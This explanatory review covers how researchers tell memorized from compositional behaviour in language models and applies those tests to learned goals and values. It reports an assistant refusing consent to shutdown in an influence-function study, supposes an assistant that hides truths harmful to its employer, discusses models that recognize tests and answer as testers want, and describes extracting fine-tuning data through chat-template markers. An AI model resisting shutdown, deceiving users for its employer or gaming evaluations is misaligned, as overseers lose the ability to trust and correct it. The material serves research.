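Nobody can list all the combinations in a language model's training data, so *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many the data could contain. The parts to be combined are skills of reasoning and style, such as metaphor or the red herring, all described on Wikipedia. A program picks k skills and one topic at random. The model must then write a passage on the topic that uses all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences, and another language model grades the passage.

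One task was to write a passage about duelling that used four skills, including everyday physics and self-serving bias. For physics, GPT-4 wrote that a duellist's victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". For self-serving bias, it had the duellist blame any defeat on "an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy".

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from 100, and pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion tasks. Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has up to 50 billion sentences, so the number of tasks does little by itself to show that a model hasn't seen an example of each.

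The argument has to rest on how rare the skills are. The researchers took random passages from RedPajama and had GPT-4 judge whether each contained a given skill or topic. After they removed 17 common skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44 percent of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22 percent. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that match a given task is at most

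0.0144ᵏ × 0.0022 × 50 billion

| Skills (k) | Matching passages per task | Tasks on which GPT-4 got full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 328 | 66% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

With five skills, at most about 7 percent of tasks have a match in the data. Even if GPT-4 had passed all of those, more than a third of its successes would be new combinations. With six skills, nearly all of its successes would be new combinations. Yu and colleagues found no such evidence of new combinations for any other model they tested.

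### How far the counting argument holds

Yu and colleagues call this result a guarantee, which is too strong, partly because the skills are not all distinct. The list includes the statistical syllogism, which applies a general rule to a particular case, and the fallacy of accident, which they define as a statistical syllogism that ignores an exception. Any passage with the fallacy therefore contains both. A set of five skills that includes this pair has only four independent parts, so the expected number of matching passages is about 4.7 instead of 0.07. For six skills that include the pair, the expected number is 0.07 instead of 0.001.

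Even distinct skills may occur together more often than they would by chance, because some kinds of writing use many of them. The researchers tested only pairs of skills for independence. If the presence of one skill doubled the frequency of each of the others, the expected number of matches would be 16 times higher for five skills, or about 1.1, and 32 times higher for six, or about 0.03.

Length causes a similar problem. The researchers measured the frequencies in three-sentence passages, but a five-skill task allows four sentences and a six-skill task allows five. If a skill's frequency rises in proportion to length, the expected number of matches is about 0.29 for five skills and 0.02 for six.

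OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in. If GPT-4's training data were ten times as large as RedPajama, the figures would be 0.7 and 0.01.

Any one of these corrections defeats the argument for five skills. The argument for six holds under each correction alone but fails when all are applied together. The sample is also small. GPT-4 attempted 100 sets of skills for each k, and by chance only about 39 sets of five and 32 sets of six would contain none of the 17 common skills. The scores of 12 and 8 percent therefore correspond to about five successes with five skills and two or three with six. Each success needed only one good passage out of three attempts.

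The grading is another weak point, because GPT-4 graded its own answers. In the easier version of the test, which included the common skills, it gave itself full marks on 36 percent of tasks with five skills. Llama 2 70B, the other grader, gave GPT-4 full marks on 63 percent, and it also graded smaller Llama models leniently. When the researchers stopped giving credit for skills that the passage mentioned by name, the 36 percent fell to 24.

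Five language researchers graded five of GPT-4's passages, and their scores differed from one another about as much as GPT-4's scores differed from their average. The researchers were stricter than the model graders about whether a passage made sense. Full marks for five skills require a point on all eight criteria, so one generous decision can turn a failure into a success.

A new combination of skills can also be loosely connected. With five skills and four sentences, only one sentence has to demonstrate two skills, and the others can demonstrate one each. Such a passage resembles a patch mosaic, in which the parts are familiar and only have to fit their neighbours. The requirement that the passage make sense is meant to exclude this, but it is the criterion on which the human and machine graders differed.

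Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, would probably score higher. But a higher score would need a new calculation, because later training data may include answers to Skill-Mix itself. Yu and colleagues found in preliminary work that training on such answers can raise a model's score, and they published only a tenth of their skills and topics to make such training harder.

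## Tracing outputs to training examples and internal structure

Two models can produce the same output in different ways. The completion about the McSweeney family, for example, could have come from a stored copy of the page or from a template with the surname filled in. To investigate how a model produced an output, researchers either change the training data and see whether the output changes, or examine the model's internal activity for signs that it represents the parts of the output separately.

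### Leaving one example out

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure how much a model's performance on a training example depends on having trained on it:

memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly, given the tokens before them. If models trained on a news report predict 80 percent of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 50 percent, the score is 0.30. The models trained without x play the same role as matched controls. Both groups predict the same text, so the difference in accuracy can't come from one group having an easier text.

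Retraining a model once for every document would be impractical, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not, so comparing the two groups gave a score for every document. Among news pages, an article in capital letters scored 0.65, a story about a suspended student 0.28, and a notice about stock options 0.04. The notice came from a template with many near-duplicates, so models could predict it almost as well without having seen it.

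A passage that appears on a hundred web pages can therefore score near zero even if a model can recite it, because deleting one of those pages changes little. Very difficult text also scores low, because even models trained on it failed to learn it. So a low score doesn't show that the model composed anything, although a high score is good evidence that a prediction depends on one document.

Researchers can use the same models to see how training on one document affects predictions of another, an effect Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual influence. In the McSweeney case, a researcher could retrain the model without any copy of the page and see whether it could still complete the passage from the template alone.

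### Estimating influence without retraining

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive. An influence function estimates, from a single trained model, what would happen if its training data included one more copy of an example. The formula is

influence of z on f = −(gradient of f)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z)

Here z is the training example and f is a quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes with each model parameter. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss, which is roughly how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect on f of adding one copy of z to the training data.

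Suppose a model has one parameter, set to the average of 99 numbers, and that average is 10. If we add the number 30 to the data, the formula gives an estimated increase of 20/99, or about 0.202. Retraining increases the parameter by exactly 0.2. The estimate is close because this model has a single best setting and training reaches it.

Neither is true of most neural networks, and influence functions have often poorly matched the results of retraining them. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore interpret their estimates as approximating how the trained model would change if it had to fit the example slightly better while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. They expect these estimates to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits (paths of computation inside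 the network). This limitation is serious here because a rule for combining parts might be such a circuit.

### What influenced an answer about being shut down

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions had about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used a faster approximation of H to study language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one of their test cases, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it would like to continue existing and learning.

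For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of words with this exchange, but their subjects had little or nothing to do with it. One was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passages had few words in common with the exchange but similar themes. In one, the spaceship computer Hal asks why its crew can't stay, and another describes a man near death in a desert.

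Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of the study, explains that if the model had spliced together training passages, the influential ones should have contained nearly the same thoughts as the answer. Passages related only by theme suggest that the model had learned more abstract concepts. As further support, the influential English passages also influenced the answers when the exchange was translated into Korean and Turkish, and this effect was much stronger in larger models.

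No single training passage had much influence on an answer. In the eight test cases that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, influences above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. An influence of 0.1 means that one more copy of the passage would raise the probability of the whole answer by about 10 percent. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence. The answers therefore drew on many passages, some much more than others.

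This is good evidence against word-for-word copying but weak evidence of composition. A model could produce the refusal because it resembles stories about characters who don't want to die, which would still be lookup, by theme instead of wording. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The coloured shapes have the same problem, because green circles and red stars would probably influence a drawing of a green star whether the model blended them or took the colour from one and the shape from the other.

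They also found that a training passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. If a model stored the two halves of a fact as separate parts with a relation between them, either order should help.

The refusal came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the influence estimates came from smaller models without that fine-tuning. The estimates help explain why the assistant could give such an answer, but not why it did. The researchers also searched only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed passages with more influence than the ones they found.

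### Checking influence estimates

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the examples that taught a model something. They removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself", from the training data. They then trained one model on the full data and another on the reduced data, using up to 5.6 billion tokens. If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", the removed sentences must have taught it the difference. The researchers could then check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

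To isolate the property, they also subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one. A sentence that has influence only because it mentions boys should affect both versions about equally, so the subtraction removes most of its score.

The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property itself, and the results varied with the property, model size and approximation method. Tracing facts is particularly difficult. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30 to 55 percent of the time. In another study, a keyword search found such documents more reliably than an influence method did.

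Their test assumes that particular examples teach a property. They point out that a model may instead acquire it by compositional generalization, in which case no set of examples fully isolates it. Misra and Mahowald had earlier removed all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from transformers' training data, and the models could still handle such phrases because related constructions remained. Attribution is therefore hardest to interpret when a model has generalized compositionally.

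*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that standard influence functions gave high scores to examples with relevant syntax, while a version based on concepts inside the model found examples closer in meaning to the behaviour. With either method, removing the highest-scoring examples from data that had made models misbehave reduced the misbehaviour. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

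### Behavioural and representational systematicity

Anyone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" also understands "the fish ate the octopus". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity and argued in 1988 that it requires mental representations whose parts keep roughly the same meaning in every combination. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) object that most tests of neural networks, including benchmarks such as SCAN, measure only behavioural systematicity, meaning whether a model responds correctly to new combinations. These tests don't measure representational systematicity, meaning whether the model's internal states are built from reusable parts.

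Correct behaviour is evidence of systematic representations only if the task can't be solved without them. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal research. Some animals seemed to understand the relations "same" and "different", but experiments showed that they were responding to how varied a set of items was.

Even a well-designed test demands a particular level of systematicity. Vegner and colleagues use three levels proposed by the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley:

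- Weak systematicity means handling new sentences in which every word is in a grammatical position it has occupied before.
- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses.
- Strong systematicity means handling words in positions they have never occupied.

They suspect that splitting SCAN at random tests only the weak level. The "jump" test is meant to measure the strong level, except for embedded clauses.

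A failure can also be misleading, because one part of a network may represent the units separately while a later part mixes them up before the output. Only examining the network's internal representations can distinguish this from a network that never separated the units.

### A network that mixes its inputs again

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) built a case of this kind in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. Their networks had to draw a blurry spot at a requested position in a square image. The horizontal coordinate x and the vertical coordinate y had separate input units, so the networks didn't have to learn to separate them. Training covered every value of x and every value of y but left out all positions in a central region.

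When asked for a spot in that region, the networks typically drew several spots in the wrong places, each with one of the two coordinates about right. The output was close to the sum of two other outputs, one for the requested x and an average of the training values of y, and one for the requested y and an average of the training values of x. The networks had overlaid stored examples, as in a blend of a green circle and a red star.

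Liang and colleagues looked for where the separation broke down by measuring, at each layer, whether small changes in x and y shifted the activity in different directions. The two coordinates became more entangled from layer to layer, and a linear readout, which estimates a coordinate from a weighted sum of the layer's activity, became less accurate.

One remedy was to show the networks each coordinate on its own as a stripe, vertical for x and horizontal for y. Networks trained only on stripes drew a cross at the withheld positions, the sum of the two stripes. Networks trained on both stripes and some spots outside the withheld region drew a single spot where the stripes would cross. With spots alone, the number of training images needed for 90 percent accuracy grew with the cube of the image's width, so doubling the width required about eight times as many images. Adding stripes to the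 training set reduced this to about twice as many.

So the networks composed when training gave them a version of each part in the same form as the output, but separate inputs alone were not enough. Liang and colleagues don't claim that this remedy works everywhere, and they leave large image generators and language models to future work.

### Reading the parts of a task from a network

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, studied networks that do compose. In their main experiment, each task was a mathematical function made by adding up to three of 16 modules, each with its own strength. A network received input numbers and a description of the task, and had to compute the function's output. The researchers withheld many combinations of modules from training and found that larger networks and more training tasks improved performance on the withheld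 combinations. The improvement depended on which tasks they trained on. When they divided the modules into two groups and never combined modules across groups in training, the networks generalized poorly.

They then trained a linear readout to recover the modules and their strengths from a network's hidden activity. They fitted it on training tasks and tested it on withheld ones, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing combinations. The scores below are R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

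| Description of the task | Modules read from the description | Modules read from the third hidden layer | Performance on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of modules and strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instructions in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The list, scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Solved examples only | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last row, a linear readout couldn't recover the modules from the input at all but recovered them well from the hidden layer, so the network must have learned them from the examples.

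The readout did worse in networks that composed badly. Across model sizes, its score accounted for 84 to 93 percent of the variation in performance on withheld combinations, depending on the type of description. Even when the input explicitly listed the modules, networks that failed to compose had lost this information in their deeper layers, as in the experiment by Liang and colleagues.

Redhardt and colleagues also tested four image generators on prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Across types of prompt, the readout accounted for 49 to 76 percent of the variation in success. This result is harder to interpret, partly because nobody can be sure which combinations were missing from the training data. The researchers also avoided layers that receive the prompt directly, but they included activity from the end of the generation process. By then, a network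 that is successfully drawing a panda will contain information about a panda, whether or not it ever represented the animal, the food and the clothing as separate parts.

They repeated the main experiment with preferences in place of mathematical modules. The network had to choose the best action in a grid world, given a combination of preferences about what to seek. It chose correctly on 82 to 92 percent of withheld cases, depending on how the task was described, and the readout recovered the preferences with an R² of 0.90 to 0.98. This shows that a network can combine preferences in much the same way as mathematical modules. But the network received its preferences as part of each task, whereas a learned goal has to come from training, and researchers don't start with a list of its parts.

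### Predicting a combination from its parts

A readout shows that the parts are present, but not how the network combines them. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a measure of the combining itself. In mathematics, a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves an operation, so that combining two things and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping each one and then combining. If a network represents phrases in this way, its internal state for "jump twice" should follow from its states for "jump" and "twice" by a rule that also works for "walk twice". The homomorphism error is the average distance between the two sides:

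error = average distance between state(A combined with B) and rule(state(A), state(B))

The researchers fit the rule to the network's states. A low fitting error is supposed to mean that the network composes parts, and a high one that it relies on memorized wholes.

An and Du trained small transformers on commands similar to SCAN's and inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. As they added more of these words, accuracy on long new commands fell from about 47 to 42 percent, and the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to these results accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy. They then trained new networks with a penalty on the error. Accuracy improved, with a p-value of 0.023 across five random seeds, so this error measure may be useful in training as well as diagnosis.

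However, the measure's definition has a weakness. An and Du compute the state of a combined phrase as the average of the states of its parts, rather than taking it from a separate part of the network. When the rule receives both parts as inputs, it only has to learn to take an average, which a linear rule could do exactly for any network, whether or not the network composes. The measured errors may therefore partly reflect how easily the rule could be fitted to a particular network's states. The correlation also comes from accuracies that span only five percentage points, and An and Du did not test large language models.

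### Two-step fact questions

A language model may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet fail to say when Barack's wife was born unless it writes out the intermediate step. In an ordinary transformer, early layers may retrieve "Michelle", but the later layers haven't learned to use that result to look up another fact. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, so the result of the first lookup can be the input to a second.

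Their artificial world had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The network was trained on every fact individually, but the two-step questions in its training used only 38,000 of them. The test questions used the other 2,000. To see whether the network had found the intermediate entity, such as Michelle, the researchers converted the activity of its middle layers into the nearest output word.

The network learned in three stages. After about 100,000 steps it had mastered the training questions. Over the next 200,000 steps its middle layers began to contain the correct intermediate entity for the test questions too, but it still couldn't reliably answer them. Its accuracy on the test questions kept rising until about a million steps. Late improvement on unseen cases, long after a network has mastered its training data, is called grokking.

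For much of this time, a researcher could read the correct intermediate entity from a network that didn't yet use it to answer. So a successful readout doesn't show that a network composes. To show that it does, researchers have to change the internal state and check whether the output changes accordingly, as Park and colleagues did when they altered a network's activity to produce small blue circles.

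He and colleagues then asked whether the long wait had given the network a new ability. They trained another network with extra two-step questions that used the 2,000 facts in both the first and second positions, but still withheld the test questions. The network learned to answer the test questions within 300,000 training steps, using the same internal path. They conclude that the path forms early for facts with plenty of two-step practice, and that grokking gradually connects the remaining facts to it.

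In a third network, the extra questions used the 2,000 facts only in the second position. Its accuracy also rose late, as in grokking, but the correct intermediate entity didn't appear in the middle layers when it answered. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". The network might still have represented the entity in a form their readout couldn't detect, so they also tested all three networks on 2,000 new facts.

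The third network memorized the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones. The other two could often use a new fact immediately if it came first in the question. When it came second, they found the right intermediate entity but failed to give the answer, unless they had much more training or many more examples. So even the networks with the intended circuit had learned a rule that worked for new facts only when they came first.

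## Applying the tests to learned goals

A model has a lookup goal if its behavior in a new situation is based on the most similar training situation. It has a compositional goal if its behavior comes from combining separate features, values or beliefs by a rule.

People generalize both by similarity and by rule. *How do we generalize?* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants learned that item A alone caused an allergic response, then predicted the effect of A and B together. Some predicted an allergic response because the pair resembled A, while others had worked out the underlying rule and predicted that the pair was safe. Some psychologists think that following a rule is just judging similarity with all attention on one feature, while others think it is a separate mechanism. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes human goals as compositional. For example, one way to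 stop being hungry is to cook, which has the sub-goal of getting the ingredients, in any order.

### A question about a missed fracture

Suppose a company trains an assistant on conversations from the clinics and law firms that use it. In the medical conversations, patients ask about their own results and the assistant tells them the truth, even when it is unwelcome. In the legal ones, people ask about the private affairs of a firm's clients and the assistant declines to discuss them. The assistant learns to be honest in medicine and discreet in law, but no training conversation requires both.

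A hospital then starts using the assistant, and a patient who is suing the hospital asks it two questions. Was the fracture visible on my first scan? What did the surgeon tell the hospital's lawyers? The fracture was visible and the patient has a right to know that, but the surgeon's conversation with the lawyers is confidential. Each of these goals fits everything the assistant did in training:

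| Learned goal | The scan | The surgeon's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup, if the message most resembles a medical case | tells | tells |
| Lookup, if the message most resembles a legal case | declines | declines |
| Honesty combined with discretion | tells | declines |
| Openness on medical topics, secrecy on legal topics | tells | declines |
| Honesty, except where it would harm the employer | declines | declines |

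The company wanted honesty combined with discretion, but an assistant that goes by topic gives the same two answers. Further questions can distinguish them. If the patient asks about the deadline for filing a claim, an honest assistant answers, while one that is secretive about legal topics declines. Similarly, an assistant that protects its employer gives the same answer as one that copies its answer from a similar legal case. Running the assistant for a patients' charity instead of the hospital can distinguish these two. The charity has nothing to lose from the truth about the scan, so the first assistant would have no reason to hide it, while the second would answer as before because the message still resembles the legal cases just as much.

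Unlike combinations of colour and shape, combinations of values also don't always have an agreed right answer. If the patient asks whether the surgeon spoke to the lawyers at all, an honest "yes" may itself reveal confidential information. Researchers have to choose a rule for such conflicts before they score the answers, and a model that follows a different but sensible rule will appear to fail.

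### What each test becomes

For most of these tests, the training set is now the data for alignment fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples or preferences meant to give it the intended behaviour and values.

| Test | Training set | Unit | Matched control | Withheld combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Fine-tuning examples | not needed | Examples from the same source that the model never saw | none |
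| Nearest neighbour | Fine-tuning examples | not needed | Distances from unused examples to their nearest training example | none |
| Withheld combinations | Situations labelled with the values they call for | A value | The same situation with one irrelevant detail changed | Two values that training never requires together |
| Recombined parts | Values shown in training answers | A value shown in an answer | New answers by the people who wrote the training answers | A pair of values in the model's answers but not in training |
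| Training examples | The data with and without certain examples | The examples that teach one value | Removing equally many unrelated examples | A situation absent from both versions |
| Model internals | Situations used to fit a readout | A value that the readout can recover | The same readout on the model before fine-tuning | Combinations kept out of the fitting |

Extraction and nearest-neighbour checks need the fewest changes because they still test for stored examples. The other tests need a list of values, and each has its own difficulty.

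For withheld combinations, a lookup goal leads to two kinds of error. A morally irrelevant change may alter the answer because it changes which training case is nearest, and a morally relevant change may leave the answer the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests irrelevant changes by instructing a language model to rewrite an ethical dilemma, changing exactly one detail, such as the weather or the time of day, and no more than 10 percent of the text.

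Rewording a moral dilemma can greatly change a model's answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports tests of the trolley dilemma, in which pulling a lever sacrifices one person to save several. GPT-4o chose to pull the lever 14 percent of the time with the original prompt, where most of its other responses were refusals or unclear, and 99 to 100 percent of the time with two other versions. OpenAI's reasoning models chose the lever 86 to 100 percent of the time in every version. But when the dilemma was whether to push a person off a footbridge, rewording the prompt raised the rate at which one of them, o3-mini, chose to push from 2 to 71 percent. A model's answer to one familiar dilemma is therefore weak evidence of a value, even if the answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

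Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, altered a well-known medical ethics case in which religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. In the altered version, the parents had already consented, which should have changed the answer, but many commercial models still recommended overriding the refusal. This looks like lookup. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

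To look for new combinations of values in a model's answers, researchers have to recognize values in text. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses a list of 265 values and 43,960 requests, each of which makes a model favour one value over another. A researcher could in principle check which of the 34,980 possible pairs of values the training answers never combine, but the values overlap. For some of them, such as respect for intellectual property, the response that counted as the strongest support was a refusal. In many models, the ranking of values largely followed how often each value went with refusing. A model that seems to combine several protective values may therefore have only a single, general tendency to refuse.

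Evidence from training examples is strongest when researchers change the data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, traced harmful answers by OLMo 2 7B to training examples, then tested the link by editing the data and retraining the model. A ranking of influential examples explains less by itself. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes a version of Olmo 3 that learned to go along with users' delusions. The most influential training example favoured compliance and the least influential favoured refusal, but the ranking couldn't explain why the model learned to comply. Finding the most influential example also doesn't show whether the model learned a behaviour by lookup or as a general trait, because there is one in either case.

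Looking for goals inside a model can also fail. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned couldn't do so. The paper's explanation is that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. This is a problem for reading goals from raw weights, but less so for reading them from hidden activity, as Redhardt and colleagues did with preferences they had given their networks.

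### Composing from the wrong units

A model can compose a goal perfectly from the wrong units, so it is not enough to test whether the goal is looked up or composed. An assistant that is honest except where honesty would harm its employer has two units and a clear rule for combining them. It could apply that rule consistently to any mixture of topics, users and employers, including ones it had never seen. It would then pass a test that checked only whether its conduct followed from separate parts.

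Evidence that a model composes is therefore not evidence that it learned the intended goal. To find this fault, a test needs a situation in which honesty harms the employer, and researchers will include one only if they think of that possibility. Composition may even make the fault worse, because a wrong unit affects every situation in which it differs from the right one, while a lookup goal may fail unpredictably in situations far from its training cases.

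Dasgupta and colleagues separate the question of which features a learner uses from the question of whether it applies them as a rule or by resemblance to stored examples. They train the same kind of model on different sets of examples and give each model the same test. For the assistant, the features could be the topic and whose information it is. The test would be a conversation on a legal topic involving the user's own information, which the assistant should disclose.

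| Condition | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Own information, medical: tell. Someone else's, legal: decline. |
| Zero shot | Own information, medical: tell. Someone else's, medical: decline. |
| Partial exposure | The two zero-shot examples, plus someone else's, legal: decline. |

In the cue-conflict condition, topic and ownership predict the right response equally well, so the test shows which one the model prefers. The company's original training data are flawed because the two cues predict the response equally well there too. Researchers can measure the model's preference as accuracy minus 0.5, which is zero if it has none.

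Partial exposure can separate a rule from resemblance. The training examples now include a medical conversation in which the assistant declines, so topic can't be the rule. A model that has learned the rule about ownership therefore tells. A model that goes by resemblance has no reason to choose, because the test shares its ownership with a case of telling and its topic with a case of declining. The difference between conditions measures how much the model relies on examples:

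reliance on examples = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

If the assistant answers correctly 95 percent of the time in the zero-shot condition and 60 percent with partial exposure, the score is 0.35. An assistant that only follows the rule scores zero. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks preferred some features over others and also relied on examples. They studied classifiers, so the result may not carry over to large assistants. But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports similar feature preferences in goal-directed agents, which generally followed an object's shape more than its colour.

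### Why conduct is hard to interpret

Even after many tests, several goals may still fit the same behaviour. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that two reward functions, which assign scores to outcomes, can lead to identical outputs in training and very different behaviour elsewhere. Differences in belief can also make the goal hard to identify. If the assistant declines to discuss the scan, it may be protecting the hospital, or it may be honest but wrongly believe that a lawsuit makes scans confidential. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour without further assumptions, even in principle. If the goal is known, behaviour can reveal the model of the world. To learn about the goal, researchers can try the reverse and fix the beliefs, for example by stating in the prompt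 that the patient has a right to the scan.

This works only if the model believes the prompt, which is hard to check. People can be fairly sure that an animal wants food, safety and mates, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes far more uncertainty about which drives, if any, a language model has. A model that only converses also takes no separate actions that could be used to check its statements. If it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement it believes.

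One response is to assign a probability to every goal that fits instead of choosing one. Suppose the five rows of the first table start out equally likely. If the assistant tells the patient about the scan and declines to discuss the surgeon, only two rows remain, at 50 percent each. The chance that it will help with the filing deadline is then also 50 percent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a related approach to beliefs and examines which actions an agent might take, given uncertainty about its model of the world. Such estimates depend on the list of candidate goals, which may omit the true one.

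A model may also fail through incompetence. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Langosco and colleagues with distinguishing failures of capability from failures of goal. In goal misgeneralization, the model competently pursues an unintended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes how this can happen when a proxy goal encourages much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in new environments. The models that recommended overriding the parents may have had good values and overlooked the sentence about consent. To check, researchers could ask the same models whether the parents had consented. If a model answers correctly and still recommends overriding them, misreading is unlikely to explain its recommendation.

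Finally, a model may recognize a test and behave as it expects the testers to want. This is especially likely with withheld combinations, because situations designed to be unlike anything in training can look artificial. Unlike incompetence, which makes a goal look worse than it is, recognition would make it look better. Researchers can disguise a test as an ordinary conversation and compare the answers, but if the model recognizes the disguised test too, its answers will agree and prove little. A model doesn't need a sophisticated goal to behave like this. If its training included many artificial ethical questions with approved answers, those questions are the training cases most similar to a test, and the model may answer the test as it learned to answer them.

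### Recovering fine-tuning examples from a model

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies one of the memorization tests directly to fine-tuning data. Special markers separate a user's words from the assistant's, and they usually appear only after a model's initial training on general text. The researchers therefore prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn. The model generated questions with answers, often very close to those in its fine-tuning data. The attack requires control over the markers, which users of closed models normally don't have.

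The researchers generated a million outputs and compared each with about 939,000 published fine-tuning examples. They measured similarity with an embedding model for text, and counted an output as memorized if its nearest example scored above 0.95. They chose this threshold by hand after looking at samples. These are some of their comparisons, slightly shortened:

| Generated question | Nearest training example | Similarity |
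|---|---|---|
| Find y from 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 | The same sum, with different wrong options | 0.986 |
| A three-year loan at 12 percent, with 5,400 rupees interest | The same loan, with answer options added | 0.97 |
| Emily was 54 inches tall and outgrew her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and outgrew her sister | 0.95 |
| Friends share a pizza of 16 slices and leave 4 | Friends share a pizza of 24 slices and leave 8 | 0.94 |
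| For which musical did Kurt Weill write "September Song"? | Who wrote "Send In the Clowns"? | 0.75 |

Comparing the texts character by character misses most of these matches. The loan question scores only 0.43 by that method, because the training example includes answer options and some reasoning. With a typical cut-off of 0.9, string matching found negligible memorization in 100,000 outputs. Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that this method undercounts by a factor of ten. They present the embedding scores as histograms and don't give the percentage above 0.95.

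They also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Some of its 100,000 outputs reproduced training questions word for word. This surprised them, because the training rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach the model to write the questions. Yet the model had become more likely to produce many of the training questions, with the probability of some rising by a factor of a million, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

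Barbero and colleagues suggest how training on answers alone might have this effect. For a small training step of size η,

change in log P(question) ≈ η × (gradient of log P(answer given question)) · (gradient of log P(question))

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and learning the answer also makes the question more probable. This explanation is speculative and leaves the actual cause in reinforcement learning open.

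To see whether the outputs were useful, they filtered them and used about 930,000 to fine-tune OLMo 2 7B, then compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the original data:

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |
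| Average of all eight benchmarks | 50.9% | 49.7% |

A similar experiment with reinforcement learning, using 57,000 extracted questions, also recovered most of the original performance on four maths benchmarks.

### Would the near-copies survive a matched control?

Barbero and colleagues report no comparison with unused examples, so they can't say how often a new question from the same source would score above 0.95. Templated questions may often do so. Someone writing another height problem about Emily could easily come up with 54 inches without copying. The researchers found more memorization among questions that appear in many versions, but an unused example of such a question would also have a close neighbour.

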